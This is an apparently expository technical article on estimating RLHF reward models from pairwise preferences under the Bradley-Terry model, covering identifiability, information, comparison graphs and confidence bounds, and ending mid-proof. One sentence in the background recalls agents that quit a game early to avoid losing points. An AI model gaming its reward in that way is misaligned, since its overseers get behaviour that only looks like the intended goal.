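# Learning a reward model from preference comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model: confidence regions, reward variance and sample size

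## Background: how a reward is learned from choices between two responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system, today usually a large language model, towards behaviour that people prefer but that nobody can define by a formula. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to give any response a numerical score, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The algorithm receives information about the labellers' preferences only through that score. Statistical analyses of how precisely a finite set of choices determines the score usually use a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

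Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. The groups wanted an alternative to hand-written reward functions, which tend to reward something that merely accompanies the goal. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method to deep neural networks. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and chose the better clip in each pair. One network learned a reward from these choices while another trained on that reward. Language-model training uses a similar method, with a prompt and a written response in place of the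 clip.

### From labelled pairs to a trained policy

A policy, in this field, is a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A language model is a policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the basic sequence. Engineers begin with a model that they have already fine-tuned on example answers, so that it can follow instructions; this is the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They draw pairs of responses, in the simplest case both from the reference policy, and labellers mark the response they prefer in each pair. (Whichever model or pair of models wrote the responses is the sampling policy.) The engineers fit a reward model $r(x, y)$ to the labels. Then they train the policy to maximise

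$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over those responses, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) justifies the penalty on statistical grounds, because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on and the penalty keeps the policy near them.

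This KL-regularised objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible text, so training only approximates the solution. The formula is still useful for reasoning. It multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential of its reward, and an error in the reward therefore goes into the exponent.

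RLHF is now one of several methods used to train a language model further after its initial training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, as in mathematics or coding. Preferences are still used to train for tone, style and other qualities that no program can check.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

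Write the reward gap between two responses as $r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a labeller prefers $y_1$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = s\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x, y_1)}$ gives the second form, where $s$ is the logistic function. Solving for the gap in reward shows that, under this model, it equals $\log(p/(1-p))$, the log-odds that the first response wins. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points likewise predicts how often one player beats the other.

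The same formula can also be derived from a model of noisy judgement. Suppose the labeller perceives each response's reward plus an independent random error, and picks the response with the larger total. Different error distributions lead to different choice models, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry form corresponds to Gumbel noise, a skewed bell-shaped distribution.

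A small example makes the numbers concrete. One prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 0 and −1.

| Comparison | Reward gap | Odds for the first response | Probability that it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.73 |
| B against C | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.73 |
| A against C | 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.88 |

The last row follows from the two above it because gaps add and odds multiply. This is a strong assumption about people, and their actual choices can violate it. Christiano and colleagues modified the model by assuming that 10% of answers were random, since people make mistakes even when one option is clearly better.

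Fitting the reward means choosing the one under which the observed labels are most probable. Let there be $n$ labelled pairs, and write $y_{w,i}$ for the winner and $y_{l,i}$ for the loser of pair $i$. If the labels are independent given the rewards, the probability of the whole set, its likelihood, is a product:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} s\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Dividing by $n$ leaves the logistic loss that reward-model training uses:

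$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log s\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\Big(1 + e^{\,r(x_i, y_{l,i}) - r(x_i, y_{w,i})}\Big).$$

Lambert notes that both versions appear in the literature. They are the same function, and the reward that minimises it is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).

The slope of the loss shows how a single label acts on the fit. If the current reward model gives probability $p$ to the choice that the labeller actually made, the label pushes the gap upwards with strength $1 - p$. A win for A over C, at $p = 0.88$, pushes with strength 0.12. A win for C over A pushes the other way with strength 0.88. (The rate at which this push changes with the gap is $p(1-p)$, the ingredient of the information matrix and so of every error bar on the reward.)

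For a single pair, the minimum has a closed form. If A beats B in $k$ of $m$ votes, the estimated gap is $\log(k/(m-k))$. With 73 wins in 100 votes, the estimate is 0.99, close to the true value of 1, and with 78 wins it is 1.27. The number of wins in 100 such votes has a standard deviation of about 4.4, so 78 wins would not be unusual.

A perfect reward model does not bring the loss to zero either. On A against B, the true rewards have an expected loss of 0.58, while a reward model that scores the two responses equally has a loss of 0.69. Most of the loss comes from disagreement in the labels that no model could remove, so the reward has to be learned from the small difference of 0.11.

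### Rewards that are linear in features

Separate votes on every pair will not do for language, where almost every response is new. The reward model has to carry over what it extracts from one response to others, and the simplest way is to describe each prompt and response together by a vector $\phi(x, y)$ of $d$ numbers and to set

$$r_\theta(x, y) = \theta^{\top}\phi(x, y).$$

In practice the features are a language model's final internal representation of the text, and engineers add one linear layer that turns them into a single score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), this representation has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3.

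With $D = \phi(x, y_1) - \phi(x, y_2)$ for the feature difference, the reward gap becomes $\theta^{\top}D$ and the win probability $s(\theta^{\top}D)$. If $D_i$ stands for the winner's features minus the loser's in pair $i$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log s(\theta^{\top}D_i).$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the feature difference as the predictor. It has no intercept, because swapping the two responses must turn $p$ into $1 - p$. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Springall (1973) with modeling ability as a linear function of features and Böckenholt (1988) with treating the model as logistic regression. It cautions that the classical theory does not carry over directly to language models, since one reward model must now cover all prompts and responses.

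*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) holds $\phi$ fixed and estimates only $\theta$ in its theoretical analysis. With $\phi$ fixed, the existing statistical theory of logistic regression applies. Actual training usually changes the features as well, so results for the linear case describe a simplified version of a real reward model.

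The three responses fit this form if each gets its own coordinate, so that $\phi$ is $(1, 0, 0)$ for A, $(0, 1, 0)$ for B and $(0, 0, 1)$ for C. The true parameter is then $\theta = (1, 0, -1)$. The feature difference for A against B is $D = (1, -1, 0)$, so the gap is $\theta^{\top}D = 1$.

### What the choices cannot fix, and what sets the unit

Take any function $f$ of the prompt alone and let $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$. Then

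$$r'(x, y_1) - r'(x, y_2) = r(x, y_1) + f(x) - r(x, y_2) - f(x) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2),$$

so every factor of the likelihood, and with it the whole likelihood, is the same for $r'$ as for $r$.

Rewards of 101, 100 and 99 therefore explain the choices among A, B and C exactly as well as 1, 0 and −1, and no number of further labels would distinguish them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe other such ambiguities for several types of data. They call the reward "partially identifiable" because even infinite data would not fully determine it. In the linear model, a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as the prompt's length, cancels in $D$, so its coefficient can take any value.

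Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt are therefore meaningful. If a reward model gives 2 to an answer about tax law and 1 to a poem written for a different prompt, nothing in the labels shows that the first is better. This holds because both responses in each pair belong to the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues remark that their analysis would also allow comparisons across prompts, and enough of those would leave only one constant undetermined for the entire reward. The usual RLHF data contain no such pairs, so researchers fix the offset by convention. Zhu and colleagues require the entries of $\theta$ to sum to zero, and Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to mean zero.

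For the trained policy the convention makes no difference. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies every term $\exp(r(x, y)/\beta)$ for that prompt by the same factor, $Z(x)$ grows by that factor too, and the two cancel. *Direct Preference Optimization* turns this into a training method. Solved for the reward, the formula for the best policy reads

$$r(x, y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

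and the last term depends on the prompt alone. It drops out of every gap, so one can put the log-ratio straight into the logistic loss and fit the policy without a separate reward model. The statistical problem remains maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry, with a different set of parameters.

Scaling the rewards, however, changes the choice probabilities. Doubling all three rewards in the example would raise A's chance against B from 0.73 to 0.88, which would not match the votes. The labels therefore determine the size of a reward gap, in a unit set by the noise in the choices. A gap of one means odds of $e$ to one, or about 2.7 to one. Zhu and colleagues note in a footnote that all rewards can be divided by a temperature, which they set to 1. This defines the unit, because choices alone determine only the ratio of reward to temperature.

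A reward gap of two thus means that labellers agree more about which response is better than they do at a gap of one. The improvement for a user is not necessarily twice as large, because a trivial difference that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than an important one that labellers often miss.

The coefficient $\beta$ is in the same unit as the reward. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy produces them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With $\beta = 0.5$, these become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and doubling every reward at $\beta = 1$ has the same effect. Rescaling a fitted reward, as Christiano and colleagues did when they gave theirs a constant standard deviation, therefore changes how far the policy moves unless $\beta$ is rescaled by the same factor.

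### Uncertain parameters, uncertain gaps, worse policies

The question of how well $n$ choices determine the reward can be asked about several quantities. Liu and colleagues list a reward parameter, a win probability, a ranking of models and the value of a policy. For RLHF, it is useful to consider parameters, reward gaps and policies separately, because the same choices can determine one well and another poorly.

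A confidence region expresses uncertainty about the parameter vector $\theta$. It is a set of parameter values, computed from the data, that contains the true value with a stated probability. The region can be unbounded in some direction without making the preference probabilities uncertain. In the example, without a convention such as requiring the entries of $\theta$ to sum to zero, it would contain both $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(101, 100, 99)$, which give the same preference probabilities.

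A reward gap $\theta^{\top}D$ is a single number for a pair of responses, and its uncertainty depends on how the errors in $\theta$ combine along $D$. The unbounded direction described above does not affect it. The pair does not have to appear in the data either. If labellers compared A with B and B with C but never A with C, we can still estimate the gap between A and C by adding the other two gaps, and its error is the sum of their errors.

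The loss from using the estimate is another quantity, defined as the true reward of the best policy minus the true reward of the policy that training produced. Zhu and colleagues call it sub-optimality and bound it separately from the error in $\theta$. Errors of equal size can have very different effects on it. If a reward model overrates A by 4, scoring it 5, a policy that always picks the top-scoring response loses nothing, because A is the best response. If the model instead overrates C by 4, scoring it 3, the same rule picks C and loses 2 units of true reward. The KL penalty reduces this loss only slightly at $\beta = 1$. Starting from a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third, the trained policy gives C a probability of 0.84 and has an average true reward of −0.73, compared with 0 for the reference policy.

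The mistake could easily go unnoticed in a check on held-out labels. If 98 of every 100 pairs compare A with B and the other two compare B with C, the true rewards predict the preferred response 73.1% of the time, and the reward model that scores C at 3 does so 72.2% of the time.

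## Scores of a fixed list of items (1929 to 2016)

The estimation problem first came up in chess. Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate the players of tournaments in which some pairs had met more often than others. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, gave every player a positive strength and assumed that a player of strength $a$ beats one of strength $b$ with probability $a/(a+b)$. The logarithm of the strength is the reward of the Bradley-Terry model. He estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood. According to Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, the first half of the paper establishes that the likelihood has a maximum by splitting tournaments into separate groups of players, and the second half computes that maximum.

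Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the method developed little for about a quarter of a century. Bradley and Terry then rediscovered the formula independently in 1952. They were studying incomplete block designs, experiments in which each judge sees only some of the items, in this case two at a time.

In both settings there is a list of $d$ items, each with one unknown reward $r_j$, and the same items come back in many comparisons. Let $n_{jk}$ be the number of comparisons between items $j$ and $k$, and $w_j$ the total number of wins of item $j$. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives one equation per item:

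$$w_j = \sum_{k \neq j} n_{jk}\, s(r_j - r_k).$$

The left side is the number of wins item $j$ had, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. For a given schedule, the fit depends only on these totals, not on which opponents an item beat.

Zermelo solved the equations iteratively. With strengths $\gamma_j = e^{r_j}$, each round replaces $\gamma_j$ by $w_j / \sum_k n_{jk}/(\gamma_j + \gamma_k)$. Suppose A beat B in 73 of 100 comparisons and B beat C in 73 of 100. Starting from equal strengths, the ratio of A's strength to B's is 1.46 after one round, 1.90 after two and 2.20 after three, and it converges to $73/27 \approx 2.70$.

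### When one item wins every comparison

The equations do not always have a finite solution. If A beat B in ten comparisons out of ten, the equation for A becomes $10 = 10\, s(r_A - r_B)$, but $s$ is always below 1. The likelihood keeps rising with the gap $r_A - r_B$, from 0.04 at a gap of 1 to 0.62 at 3 and 0.9995 at 10, so the MLE of the gap is infinite. An optimiser will still return a finite gap, whose size depends on its stopping rule.

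In 1957, L. R. Ford Jr. gave the exact condition for the maximum-likelihood scores to be finite and unique up to a shared constant. For every division of the items into two non-empty groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. If no items from the two groups were compared, the offset between the groups' scores can take any value. If they were compared and one group won every time, the likelihood keeps increasing as the offset grows, so there is no finite estimate. This happens even if only one item has a perfect record.

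Ten wins out of ten still put a lower limit on the gap, because A would win all ten less than 5% of the time if the gap were below 1.05. They don't put an upper limit on it. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how a penalty on large rewards or a prior distribution can give a finite estimate. Some priors amount to adding fictitious results to the data. One fictitious win for each side gives a gap of $\log(11/1) = 2.40$, and half a win for each side gives $\log(10.5/0.5) = 3.04$. The ten labels give no reason to prefer either of these priors.

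### How much one label contributes

Take a single pair with true gap $g$ and win probability $p = s(g)$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the first item wins comparison $i$ and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of $n$ labels is

$$\ell(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log s(g) + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - s(g))\,\big].$$

The logistic function has derivative $s(1-s)$, which makes both derivatives simple:

$$\ell'(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p), \qquad \ell''(g) = -\,n\,p(1-p).$$

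Statisticians call the first derivative the score. At the true gap each term $y_i - p$ averages zero and has variance $p(1-p)$, so the score has variance $n\,p(1-p)$. The second derivative has the same size, and it measures how sharply the log-likelihood bends at its peak. Near the peak the error of the MLE is roughly the score divided by this curvature, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) \approx \frac{n\,p(1-p)}{\big(n\,p(1-p)\big)^2} = \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

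Each label therefore adds $p(1-p)$ to the information about the gap. Lopsided comparisons have less noisy outcomes, but they add little information because their win probability barely changes with the gap. Raising the gap from 1 to 1.1 raises the win probability by 1.9 percentage points, while the same increase from a gap of 4.6, where the win probability is 0.99, raises it by only 0.09 points. Information is the square of this sensitivity divided by the variance of the label, or $[p(1-p)]^2/[p(1-p)] = p(1-p)$.

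The Wald interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, puts the estimate into the variance formula and treats the error as normal. For 95% confidence it is

$$\hat g \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n\,\hat p(1 - \hat p)}}.$$

In the running example A beats B with probability 0.73, so 100 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.23 for the gap between their scores. If A wins 73 of them, the 95% interval for the gap is 0.99 ± 0.44, which corresponds to win probabilities between 0.63 and 0.81. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 takes $n = (1.96/0.1)^2/(p(1-p))$ comparisons.

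| Win probability | Reward gap | Information per label | Comparisons for ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | about 1,540 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 0.20 | about 1,950 |
| 0.88 | 2 | 0.10 | about 3,660 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | about 39,000 |

The estimated variance also equals one over the number of wins plus one over the number of losses, so the rarer outcome contributes most of it. The 39,000 comparisons in the last row would contain about 390 upsets, and that count determines nearly all of the precision.

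The Wald interval also becomes unreliable here. With 100 comparisons at a win probability of 0.99, there is a 37% chance of no upsets, in which case no finite estimate exists and the interval can't be computed. With one or two upsets the interval exists, but the normal approximation behind it is poor.

### The comparison graph

For a whole list, draw a point for each item and a line between any two that have met. With one coordinate per item, the feature difference $D$ has 1 for one of the two items, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. The derivation for a single pair carries over, and the information matrix is

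$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, D_i D_i^{\top}.$$

Take 100 comparisons of A with B and 100 of B with C, each carrying 0.197 of information per label. The total information is then

$$nI = 19.7 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entry for two items is minus the weight of the line joining them, which is the number of comparisons times $p(1-p)$. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of the lines that meet at that item, so every row sums to zero. This matrix is a weighted graph Laplacian. It has no ordinary inverse, because raising all rewards by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) therefore uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix in every direction orthogonal to that shift.

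The standard error of a single reward depends on the convention that fixes the offset. In the example with only A and B, if B's reward is set to zero, A's reward has a standard error of 0.23 and B's has none. If the two rewards must sum to zero, each has a standard error of 0.11. The gap between them has a standard error of 0.23 under both conventions, so it is better to report gaps.

This design has no direct comparisons of A with C. The two estimated gaps that lead from A to C come from separate labels, so their variances add to give $1/19.7 + 1/19.7 = 0.10$. When separate routes connect the same two items, their information (the inverse of variance) adds instead. Variances therefore combine in the same way as resistances in series and in parallel.

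| Comparisons | Total labels | Standard error of the gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A with C, 100 times | 100 | 0.31 |
| A with B and B with C, 100 times each | 200 | 0.32 |
| A with C, 200 times | 200 | 0.22 |
| All three pairs, 100 times each | 300 | 0.22 |

At this gap, comparing through B takes about twice as many labels for the same precision. If B is halfway between A and C, comparing through B becomes more precise for the same number of labels once the gap between A and C exceeds about 3.3, a win probability of 0.965, because more even comparisons give more information. With a gap of 4, for example, 200 direct comparisons would give a standard error of 0.53, and 100 on each side of B would give 0.44.

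All of this assumes that odds multiply along the chain. Hamilton and his co-authors quote a 1983 claim by Thomas Jech that this is the one correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which they find "a little bold". Under a weaker assumption, strong stochastic transitivity, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Two rates of 0.73 then imply only that A beats C with probability 0.73 or more, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.88. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that under a parametric model such as Bradley-Terry, a connected graph is enough for the estimates to converge to the truth. Under strong stochastic transitivity alone, there are connected graphs on which no method converges, however many labels it gets.

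### Lists that grow with the data

The Wald interval assumes a fixed list of items and a growing number of comparisons. A rating system often gains new items as fast as it gains results, so the number of unknown scores also grows, a case that classical theory does not cover directly. In 1999, Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao studied a list that grows without limit while every pair is compared the same fixed number of times, which can be once. According to *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025), they showed that the largest error among all the scores shrinks to zero and the errors become normally distributed.

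This works because any two items share $d - 2$ opponents, and each shared opponent links them by a two-step chain. *Wilks' theorems in the β-model* (2022) explains that the proof uses these chains. The proof replaces the inverse of the information matrix with a diagonal matrix plus a constant. The constant cancels in the gap between two scores, so the variance of the gap is one over the total weight of the first item's comparisons plus one over the total weight of the second's. If 101 evenly matched items have all met once, each item has a total weight of $100 \times 0.25 = 25$. The standard error of any gap is then about 0.28, although the two items have met only once.

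The theorem assumes a limit on how fast the spread of the true rewards grows with the length of the list. According to *Wilks' theorems in some exponential random graph models* (2012), a condition of this kind is necessary for the MLE to exist with high probability. Without it, Ford's condition is likely to fail.

Fang and colleagues trace how far later work relaxed the requirement that every item be compared with every other. In these models, each pair is compared with small probability $q$, independently of the rewards. A 2020 result needed $q$ of order $(\log d)^3/d$. Analyses that refit the model with one item left out lowered this to $(\log d)/d$, the level at which a random graph becomes connected. Ignoring constants, for $d = 10{,}000$ items, the number of items each one is compared with falls from 9,999 to about 780 and then to about 9. Normal approximations for graphs nearly as sparse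 followed in 2023.

Real schedules are rarely random, though. The supplement to the same review measures connectivity by the second-smallest eigenvalue of a normalised Laplacian, which is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if few comparisons link its parts. A random graph with 1,000 items and 16,481 comparisons has a value of 0.67. Professional tennis, with 1,103 players and 125,137 matches, has a value of 0.05, because players of different eras are linked only through chains of other players. A 2025 result covers fixed, uneven graphs if no item has vastly more comparisons than another, but there is still no general theory.

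### What no estimator can beat

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, whose full version appeared in 2016, asked a different question: how small can any method make its worst-case error with a finite number of labels? They assumed that

- someone fixes the schedule before seeing any labels, and its graph is connected;
- the labels are independent;
- all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$ for a known $B$ and sum to zero;
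- the log-likelihood of a label has at least some minimum curvature over that range.

For Bradley-Terry, this minimum is the worst-case curvature $\gamma$, the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ over reward gaps up to $2B$. It is 0.105 when $B = 1$. The worst-case error is infinite without the bound on the rewards.

Their results concern two kinds of error. The first is the squared error of the gap, averaged over the pairs in the data. Its best achievable value is of order $d/n$ whatever the graph looks like. The second is the squared error of the rewards, summed over all items. It depends on the design covariance $L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i D_i^{\top}$, the Laplacian without the factors $p(1-p)$, through its second-smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_2(L)$:

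$$c\,\frac{d^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{worst-case total squared error} \;\le\; C\,\frac{d}{\lambda_2(L)\,n}.$$

The lower bound holds for every estimator once $n$ is large enough, and the MLE achieves the upper bound. The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on $B$ but not on $n$ or $d$, and the gap between the bounds widens quickly as $B$ grows. Every $D_i^{\top}D_i$ equals 2, so the eigenvalues of $L$ sum to 2 and $\lambda_2(L)$ cannot exceed $2/(d-1)$. A graph that comes within a constant factor of this limit is optimal up to a constant factor, and its total error is of order $d^2/n$. The error per item is then of order $d/n$, so the number of labels must grow in proportion to the number of items to keep each reward equally accurate.

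The table lists their orders of magnitude next to a calculation for 11 evenly matched items, with 1,000 comparisons divided equally among the lines of each graph.

| Schedule | Total squared error (Shah and colleagues) | Standard error of the least certain gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every item meets every other | $d^2/n$ | 0.20 |
| One central item meets all others | $d^2/n$ | 0.28 |
| A chain, each item meets its neighbours | between $d^3/n$ and $d^4/n$ | 0.63 |

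These bounds are as bad for two dense groups joined by a single pair as for the chain. In simulations with 40 trials per setting, Shah and colleagues found the largest errors for these two designs and the smallest for those in the first two rows of the table.

A model can predict held-out labels well even when its scores are inaccurate. If the comparison graph has two dense groups of items joined by one bridge, the model predicts held-out labels about as well as it would on a better-connected graph, because almost all held-out pairs lie inside a group. The estimated offset between the groups may still be badly wrong, and more labels of the same kind reduce that error very slowly.

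### Responses that appear only once

Chess players compete in many tournaments, but a response from a language model usually appears in only one comparison. Fang and colleagues count 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, so its graph consists almost entirely of separate pairs. If every response has its own free reward, Ford's condition fails in each pair, because the winner has won every comparison it was in. The MLE would make the reward gap infinite in about 160,000 pairs and leave the offsets between pairs undetermined.

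Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between the answers of two models, applies the same formula to a fixed list of items, the models themselves. It had collected 136,000 comparisons among 53 models, according to the review. If these were spread evenly over all pairs and the models were well matched, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores would be about 0.04.

If each response in RLHF has its own free reward, repeating comparisons would not put those rewards on a common scale. About 1,950 labels on one pair of responses would be enough to estimate a reward gap of 1 to within ±0.1, but would give no information about the next prompt. Ranking more responses per prompt helps only with the rewards for that prompt. UltraFeedback, another public dataset, has four responses for each of 64,000 prompts, and its comparison graph is still disconnected.

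A reward model computes every reward with one shared function, so the graph no longer has to be connected. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a measure of connectivity that covers both fixed lists and reward models. The measure reduces to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian for a fixed list, and to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix for a reward that is linear in features.

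## Confidence regions for a reward built on features (2017 to 2026)

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a learned reward in 2017 with no guarantee of how close the fitted reward was to the true one. OpenAI also had no such guarantee when it trained the language model InstructGPT with RLHF in 2022.

Shah and colleagues had already proved bounds on the error of the MLE for fixed lists of items. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues extended the upper bound to a reward $\theta^{\top}\phi(x, y)$ with arbitrary fixed features.

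### What the bound states

Let $D_i$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second in pair $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. The pairs are fixed before anyone labels them, and the labels are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model with true parameter $\theta^{*}$. Feature vectors have length at most 1, and $\theta^{*}$ has length at most a known number $B$. The MLE $\hat\theta$ maximizes the likelihood over parameters of length at most $B$. The design covariance is $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i D_i^{\top}$, and $\|v\|_M$ means $\sqrt{v^{\top} M v}$.

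Then for any $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^{*}\|^2_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \;\le\; C\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2B} + e^{-2B}},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant and $\gamma$ is the worst-case curvature for reward gaps of up to $2B$. The lemma as printed has $B$ in place of $2B$ in the formula for $\gamma$. The proof has $2B$, which is correct, because two feature vectors of length 1 can differ by a vector of length 2. At $B = 1$ the slip would change $\gamma$ from 0.105 to 0.197 and understate the number of labels needed by a factor of 3.5.

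The norm on the left looks abstract, but for $\lambda = 0$ it has a simple meaning:

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^{*}\|^2_{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(D_i^{\top}\hat\theta - D_i^{\top}\theta^{*}\big)^2.$$

This is the squared error of the reward gap, averaged over the pairs in the data. The lemma bounds that average, and it bounds the errors in other gaps only as far as the compared pairs determine those gaps. In one simulation, Zhu and colleagues compared one pair of responses $n - 1$ times and another pair once. The weighted error fell as $n$ rose from 10 to 500, as predicted. But the second pair has weight $1/n$ in the average, so at $n = 500$ an error of 1 in its gap adds only 0.002.

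The term with $\lambda$ handles directions that no pair covers. $\lambda$ can be zero if $\Sigma$ is invertible or if the convention that fixes the offset removes every uncovered direction. Otherwise, a $\lambda$ of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/(\gamma^2 B^2 n)$ makes the second term about as large as the first.

### Why it holds

The proof combines a lower bound on the curvature of the loss with an upper bound on how large the labels can make its gradient at the true parameter. It is easiest to follow when $\lambda = 0$ and $\Sigma$ is invertible. Let $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^{*}$.

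The second derivative of the logistic loss $L$ is

$$\nabla^2 L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(\theta^{\top}D_i)\big(1 - s(\theta^{\top}D_i)\big)\, D_i D_i^{\top}.$$

Every factor $s(1-s)$ is at least $\gamma$ as long as $\theta$ has length at most $B$. Both $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^{*}$ satisfy this, and so does every point on the line between them, which is why the estimator has to respect the limit. A Taylor expansion along that line gives

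$$L(\hat\theta) \;\ge\; L(\theta^{*}) + \nabla L(\theta^{*})^{\top}\Delta + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|^2_{\Sigma}.$$

This property is called strong convexity: the loss rises at least as fast as a parabola in every direction that the data cover.

Since $\hat\theta$ minimises the loss, $L(\hat\theta) \le L(\theta^{*})$. Therefore

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|^2_{\Sigma} \;\le\; -\nabla L(\theta^{*})^{\top}\Delta \;\le\; \|\nabla L(\theta^{*})\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma},$$

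where the last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Dividing by $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ leaves $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma} \le (2/\gamma)\,\|\nabla L(\theta^{*})\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. An optimiser that stops slightly short of the minimum adds a correspondingly small term.

What remains is the gradient at the true parameter, which is pure label noise:

$$\nabla L(\theta^{*}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)\,D_i.$$

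The terms are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms drop out of the expected squared norm. Each $y_i - p_i$ has variance at most 1/4, so the expected squared norm is at most $\frac{1}{4n^2}\sum_i D_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}D_i$. The sum equals $n\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = nd$, so the expectation is at most $d/(4n)$. The dimension enters the bound here because noise can push the estimate in $d$ independent directions.

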